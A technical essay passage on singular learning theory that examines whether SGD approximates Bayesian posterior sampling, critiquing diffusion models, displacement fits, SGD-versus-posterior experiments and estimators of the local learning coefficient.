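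The post correctly presents (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ as a case where SGD fails to find the most degenerate point even without a barrier. However, the line w₁ = 0 and the origin have the same learning coefficient λ and differ only in multiplicity m. The posterior density along the line is proportional to 1/|w₂| away from the origin, so the posterior concentrates at the origin only logarithmically. The experiment therefore shows that SGD can fail to concentrate at a point with larger m even though the posterior does.

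The model f = x²y³ shows the same failure for λ. With pure-noise targets, its loss is proportional to x⁴y⁶, so λ is 1/4 on the y-axis away from the origin and 1/6 on the x-axis. The gradient of f is zero on both axes, so SGD that starts on the y-axis does not move. But in Larsson's limit, Langevin dynamics would drift along the y-axis at −3/(2Y), reach the origin and continue along the x-axis.

The post acknowledges that its models have only one or two parameters, are linear in the inputs and use synthetic Gaussian data. It also notes that large language models are not usually trained to convergence and that their critical points tend to be saddles. All the gradients of a large network are unlikely to vanish together, but those for a single unit can. If all the weights into and out of a hidden tanh unit without a bias are zero, every gradient with respect to those weights is zero, whatever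 the data. SGD cannot reactivate such a unit, but the noise in Langevin dynamics would do so at the next step.

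## Whether SGD can match the Bayesian posterior without diffusing

In the model f = xy, label noise moves SGD to the crossing of the two valleys, where the posterior also concentrates. It is much less clear that anything similar happens in a large network. A commenter on the online post *My impression of singular learning theory* accepts that SGD should favour broad basins but knows of no mechanism that would draw it to singular points in particular.

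The post assumes that SGD has a stationary distribution proportional to exp(−L/T), so it does not look for a mechanism. It counts how many parameter settings compute each function, and concludes that SGD reaches a function with probability proportional to this count, weighted by the function's loss. Another reader objects with the example of the model f = xy, where the best-fitting product is 0. Singular learning theory favours the origin over the other points on the two axes, but the post's count does not distinguish between them, because they all give the zero function. The post's author replies by asking why it matters which of these points SGD reaches.

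SGD could match the Bayesian posterior over functions without matching the posterior over parameters. Moving along a valley where the function never changes affects only the parameters, so SGD would not need to spread along such valleys. Position along a valley does matter if the network's outputs on the training data stay fixed but its predictions on new inputs change, as often happens when a network has more parameters than training examples.

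Daniel Murfet acknowledged in a 2024 AXRP interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification. Murfet's group uses the theory to suggest what to look for, then checks it by experiment. For example, the theory predicts that Bayesian learning proceeds in jumps. In language models of about three million parameters, the group found four or five stages of training, most of them barely visible in the loss curve.

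### SGD as diffusion through a porous material

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that SGD resembles posterior sampling. They conclude that if SGD has a long-run distribution near a solution, that distribution is a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to some power.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker model SGD as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the low-loss parameters. In open space, a random walker's distance from its starting point grows as t^(1/2). In a porous material, dead ends and bottlenecks slow this to t^(1/k) for some k above 2. The model uses the relation k = 2λ/s from physics, with the local learning coefficient as λ. Here s is the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly the walker reaches places it has not visited.

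The density p of the parameters then follows

𝒟ₜ^α p = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L)

where 𝒟ₜ^α is a fractional time derivative, which slows the diffusion by giving weight to the past. D is the diffusion coefficient and γ scales the pull of the loss. (The paper prints a minus sign before γ, which would make the density highest where the loss is highest.) In a region where D is constant, the steady state is

p ∝ exp(−γL/D)

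With γ = 1 and a flat prior, raising this density to the power nD gives the posterior, exp(−nL). That step works for any density of the form exp(−L/D), so the result depends on the claim that SGD has such a density, with the same D in every direction. This density is constant along the floor of a valley, so the model assumes that SGD spreads along the floor, contrary to the argument from null directions.

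### What the displacement fits measure

To test their model, Hennick and De Baerdemacker tracked how far the weights of trained networks moved from their starting point. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this distance against the logarithm of time. The model predicts a slope of s/(2λ).

| Network | Estimated λ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76 | 0.32 |
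| TinyStories-33M | 39 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 72 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 | 74 | 0.004 |
| VGG16 | 160 | 0.001 |

The fits are very good, with r² of at least 0.98, but they don't depend on λ. The regression determines only the slope, which the paper multiplies by 2λ to get s, so a different λ would change s but not the fit. The paper also checks the predicted inequality s ≤ λ, but this is equivalent to a slope of at most ½, so it only confirms that the weights spread no faster than Brownian motion.

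The results give little sign that λ controls the slope. TinyLlama-15M and the two ResNets have similar values of λ, but their slopes differ by a factor of about 80. These networks also differ in architecture and training, so a better comparison is a set of 50 MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their estimates of λ were all between 18 and 24, while s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5, corresponding to slopes from about zero to a third. Hennick and De Baerdemacker report a strong correlation between λ and total displacement on MNIST, for large batches and small learning rates. But this could be because networks that learned more both moved further and became less degenerate.

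The fits also do not show which directions the weights moved in. The language models trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. In the linear model, a direction with curvature 10 needs about 5,000 steps at that rate to approach its full spread, so noise in sharply curved directions could by itself produce a slope near ½. The ResNet weights had almost stopped moving, since a slope of 0.004 means that displacement grows by only 3% between the first step and the two-thousandth.

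### The moons experiment

Hennick and De Baerdemacker then compared SGD with the posterior. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to separate 512 data points that form two interlocking half-moons. They ran SGD from 500 random starting points, for 200 epochs each, at η = 0.01 and B = 128. The solutions tended to have low values of λ. To approximate the posterior, they ran stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and calculated how much of the SGD distribution and how much of the approximate posterior fell into each cluster.

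The SGD and posterior distributions over the clusters initially differed, with SGD favouring one cluster. After tempering, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

Part of this agreement comes from a free parameter. The model sets the diffusion coefficient to

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s)

where ξ is the length scale over which the model averages out small irregularities. Hennick and De Baerdemacker computed the divergence between the observed and predicted SGD distributions for a range of values of ξ, and used the results to choose ξ = 0.5. This choice also determines whether D rises or falls with λ. If s = 10 and λ increases from 20 to 30, D falls from 1/4 to 1/16 at ξ = 2, but rises from 4 to 16 at ξ = 0.5. The paper's text says that D is larger when λ is small, which is the opposite of what its chosen scale implies.

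Even a perfect match would not show that SGD diffuses. The runs had 500 different starting points, so their spread over the clusters could come entirely from the initialization, without any run moving from one cluster to another. A drift towards low trace could also help explain the low values of λ. Because the Langevin chains began at SGD's solutions, they could have missed parts of the posterior that SGD never reaches.

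### Replacing the diffusion matrix by a multiple of the identity

The paper's appendix tries to justify using the same diffusion coefficient in every direction. It starts from a diffusion matrix proportional to the Hessian, D = (η/B)H, and notes that nearly all the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero late in training, so D has low rank. It then proves that η, B and a number a can be chosen to make the difference between D and aI arbitrarily small, where I is the identity matrix.

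The proof works because D shrinks in proportion to η/B and a can shrink with it, so the difference between D and aI also goes to zero. The error relative to the size of D does not shrink. If D has rank r in d dimensions, the sum of the squared entries of D − aI is at least 1 − r/d times that of D, whatever the choice of a. Chaudhari and Soatto measured noise ranks of at most 2% of the number of parameters, which makes this fraction at least 98%. The proof sets a to the largest eigenvalue of D. If that eigenvalue dominates the others, the squared error is about d − 1 times the sum of the squared entries of D, so approximating D by zero would be more accurate.

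For the model f = xy at the point (1, 1), the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the best choice of a is η/B. This halves the diffusion coefficient across the valley, from 2η/B to η/B, and adds diffusion with coefficient η/B along the null direction, where D gives no noise.

Isotropic noise eventually spreads the parameters over an entire bounded valley, however small a is. Reducing η/B delays this but doesn't prevent it. If the noise along the valley is exactly zero, however, the parameters never start to diffuse along it. A small difference between two noise matrices can therefore lead to very different long-run distributions. Smith and Le (2017) state in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if the gradient noise were constant and isotropic. Larsson's result about movement between singular strata also assumes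 isotropic noise.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theorem on escape times has the same difficulty. It states that the time to pass through a degenerate region is proportional to the region's low-loss volume, but it assumes that diffusion along the degenerate directions is isotropic.

### The potential that SGD minimizes

Chaudhari and Soatto keep the noise anisotropic and ask what SGD minimizes in that case. Let ρ be SGD's stationary density and let T = η/(2B). Defining Φ = −T log ρ makes the density equal to exp(−Φ/T), so Φ takes the place of the loss. They prove that the distribution of SGD's parameters moves steadily towards the minimum of

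E[Φ] − T · (entropy)

where the average and the entropy are those of the current distribution.

The entropy term produces a wide spread only where Φ is flat, and Φ can be steep where the loss is flat, so the term need not restore the posterior's bias towards volume. In the quadratic bowl with C = H, SGD's stationary variance is T in every direction, so Φ = |w|²/2. A direction with curvature 0.01 in the loss therefore has curvature 1 in Φ, and the entropy term gives it no extra width.

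Φ may not be well defined along exactly null directions. Chaudhari and Soatto assume that SGD has a unique stationary distribution, but in a softmax classifier, SGD never changes the sum of the output biases. Each starting value of the sum therefore leads to a different long-run distribution, and no single Φ describes them all.

Chaudhari and Soatto also argue that anisotropic noise makes SGD travel in closed loops, which would be another departure from Langevin dynamics. They trained a small network on 7 × 7 images of digits for 100,000 epochs and recorded its weights after each one. The weights had slow components and stayed correlated over long periods, whereas they say the autocorrelation of Brownian motion decays quickly. However, the positions of Brownian motion also stay correlated for a long time, and only its individual steps are uncorrelated. Chaudhari and Soatto measured correlations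 between positions, which the loss's weak pull in nearly flat directions could produce without any loops. Anisotropic noise also doesn't always cause loops. In the bowl with C = H, the loss gradient Hw equals C∇Φ, so there is no remaining force to rotate the parameters.

### A preference for volume from the initialization

The argument's second premise covers only the effects of noise, but where a run ends also depends on where it starts. Random starting points can make a run more likely to end in a large region, even before noise has any effect. If every run flowed downhill without noise, the probability of ending in a region would be the probability of starting at a point that flows into it.

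The model f = xy, with best-fitting product 1, shows how close training from random initial values can come to the posterior without diffusion. The initial x and y are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which is also the prior. Gradient flow conserves Q = x² − y², so Q has the same distribution after training as before. In the low-temperature posterior, Q instead has its prior distribution conditioned on xy = 1.

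The balanced part of the valley is where |Q| is below 2 and both weights have sizes between 0.64 and 1.55. For σ = 1, gradient flow ends there with probability 79%, and the posterior probability of that region is 68%. These roughly agree, even though gradient flow has no noise. For σ = 10, the probabilities are about 4% and 18%, so the agreement depends on the scale of the initialization.

### A million SGD runs compared with a million posterior samples

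In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for neural networks, using functions instead of parameters. Their main experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, using squared error, to tell odd digits from even ones on 10,000 MNIST images. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions.

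They trained the network a million times from random starting weights, stopping each run after the first epoch with no training errors. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes a Bayesian network in the limit of infinite width.

SGD and the posterior each put 90% of their probability on the same few tens of functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples held 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The probabilities that SGD and the posterior gave a function were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. If all functions were equally likely, the probability of three or fewer errors would be about 10⁻²⁵.

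Mingard and colleagues attribute most of this agreement to the network's architecture. If the likelihood depends only on whether a function fits the training labels, the posterior probability of each function that fits is proportional to its prior volume, the probability that random weights compute it. The preference for some functions over others is therefore present before training starts. Training also stopped at the first epoch without errors, so SGD had no time for a long random walk among solutions.

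Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, which has no minibatch noise. It describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with an infinitesimal learning rate, so the only randomness comes from the starting weights. Its average test error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the posterior, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability and 77.5% of the posterior's. Random starting weights alone therefore reproduced much but not all of the agreement. The researchers suggest that the infinitesimal learning rate may be why the kernel missed the other functions.

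They also found strong correlations for other architectures, datasets and optimizers, including a recurrent network trained on film reviews with Adam. The match was looser with cross-entropy loss, possibly because they had to approximate the posterior further. The choice of optimizer made a smaller difference. Changing the batch size also changed Adam's distribution, although adjusting the learning rate could compensate.

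None of these experiments tests the learning coefficient. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, so it contains no information about where in a valley the parameters lie or whether they are near a singular point. With only 100 test images and two classes, many different networks also count as the same function. The results show that SGD can come close to the posterior over functions without having time to diffuse among the solutions.

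### Random networks that fit the data

If volume alone explains good generalization, then randomly chosen networks that fit the training data should also generalize. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) using methods that need no gradients. One method draws random parameters until it finds a network that classifies every training example correctly, which is exact posterior sampling for a likelihood that requires a perfect fit. Another is pattern search. Both reached about the same test accuracy as SGD on small training sets, where such methods are feasible.

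In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a similar result for deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. They draw the weights of a network of width W and depth D uniformly from a bounded box, and keep only the networks that fit every training target to within a tolerance τ. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can fit the same targets to within τ/2.

The main idea is to compare two volumes. A network is bad if it misses new targets by more than τ with probability above t. A given bad network fits all n training examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−nt). So bad networks that fit the data occupy, on average, less than a fraction e^(−nt) of the box.

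Good networks occupy a larger fraction because the small network can be embedded in the large one in many ways. Only the weights into the units that the small network uses, about wWD of them, have to stay close to particular values, and the rest can vary freely. The fraction of good networks is therefore about e^(−c·wWD), where c includes logarithmic factors and grows at most in proportion to d. Bad networks become a negligible share of those that fit once nt is well above c·wWD, so the error rate is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

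For a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 that contains a suitable network of width 10 and depth 3, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. If m of the training labels are corrupted, the bound becomes roughly W(wD + m)d/n. If the corrupted fraction stays constant as n grows, and the depth grows suitably with n, the bound approaches W times that fraction, so it is informative only if the fraction is well below 1/W.

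Madhow and Wang stress that this learner is infeasible to run, and their theorem does not imply that SGD samples from the same distribution. But the theorem makes good test accuracy weaker evidence that SGD samples the posterior. If most well-fitting networks, by volume, also generalize, an algorithm could choose among them very differently than posterior sampling does and still have a low test error.

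### Measuring volume directly

A more specific test would compare SGD's networks with networks drawn in proportion to parameter-space volume at the same training loss. Physicists call the logarithm of this volume the microcanonical entropy. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) estimates it for a small network by drawing parameters at random and recording the losses. The paper confirms the results with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which adjusts its sampling until it visits common and rare loss levels about equally often.

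Almost no random draw of a large network's parameters has a low loss, so measuring the volume around a given solution is more practical. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this by finding how far the parameters can move from their trained values in different directions before the predictions change by more than a set amount. In d dimensions, each direction contributes to the volume in proportion to the d-th power of this distance, so the few directions with the largest distances can account for most of the volume.

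Suppose d = 1,000 and the distance is 1 in half of the directions and 1.1 in the rest. The volume is then about 10⁴¹ times that of a ball of radius 1. Averaging the logarithm of the volume over directions would give only about 10²¹. The paper corrects for this kind of underestimate by sampling the long directions more often. It predicts that, among networks with low training loss, those that generalize better have larger neighbourhoods, and that the neighbourhood usually shrinks during training.

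### Estimating the local learning coefficient of a trained network

Exploring outwards from a solution in the same way also gives an estimate of λ. Suppose V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ near the trained parameters w\*. Under the density exp(−L/T), the excess loss ε then has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) e^(−ε/T), which has mean λT. So to estimate λ, one can run Langevin dynamics near w\*, average the excess loss and divide by T. At an ordinary quadratic minimum, each direction contributes ½ to λ.

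Furman and Lau use T = (log n)/n, which is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for a million examples. They run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics from w\*, with a penalty γ|w − w\*|² that keeps the parameters nearby.

The sampler's isotropic noise provides the spread that SGD lacks, so the estimate depends on the loss around w\*, not on how training reached w\*. In Furman and Lau's deep linear networks, for example, w\* was a set of randomly generated weights that no SGD run had reached. For f = x²y, the sampler's estimate of λ on the y-axis away from the origin should be close to ¼ with enough data, even though SGD cannot move from any point there.

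In the linear model with C = H, SGD's own fluctuations would measure the trace of the Hessian, whereas λ in a bowl is half the number of curved directions. A direction of curvature h has variance η/(2B), which adds ηh/(4B) to the average loss. Summed over all directions, the excess is η tr(H)/(4B).

The sampler's minibatch gradients add their own noise, which can bias the estimate. Furman and Lau compared their method with a sampler that uses full gradients, in small ReLU networks with up to 100,000 examples, and the two agreed almost exactly. But the labels in that test contained no noise, so minibatch noise was weak near w\*. With noisy labels and the same settings (batches of 32 and a step size of 10⁻⁵), minibatches would add about six times as much variance as the injected noise in a direction where the gradient variance is 1. A smaller step size would reduce this ratio. At w\*, minibatches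 add no noise along exactly null directions.

The penalty determines which nearly flat directions the estimate includes. A direction of curvature h contributes

½ · h/(h + 2γT)

so it counts almost fully if h is much larger than 2γT and hardly at all if h is much smaller. For a million examples, this threshold is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ at γ = 1 and 3 × 10⁻³ at γ = 100. The estimate therefore describes degeneracy at a chosen scale. This makes it useful even where Vaintrob's objection to the large-n limit applies, but two estimates are comparable only if their settings match.

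The estimate of λ also depends on the length of the sampling run. Hennick and De Baerdemacker took 400 consecutive steps from w\*, without discarding any early ones. The excess loss starts at zero and takes time to build up, so their estimates may be too low. Some were negative, mostly near initialization. An estimate is negative when the sampled losses are lower than the loss at w\*, which means that w\* was not a minimum and the usual definition of λ does not apply.

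Researchers can use these estimates to follow changes in a network without assuming that SGD samples the posterior. Levine describes how the estimated λ jumps at certain points in training, as new internal structure forms. Researchers have also used related estimators to identify tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model.

Levine gives the theorem that the expected error of Bayesian prediction, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, is about λ/n. The theorem is about predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas SGD produces a single network, so using λ to predict how well that network generalizes requires a further argument. λ also does not determine how often SGD finds a given solution, which for the loss (w − c)⁶(w + c)⁴ depended on where the runs began.
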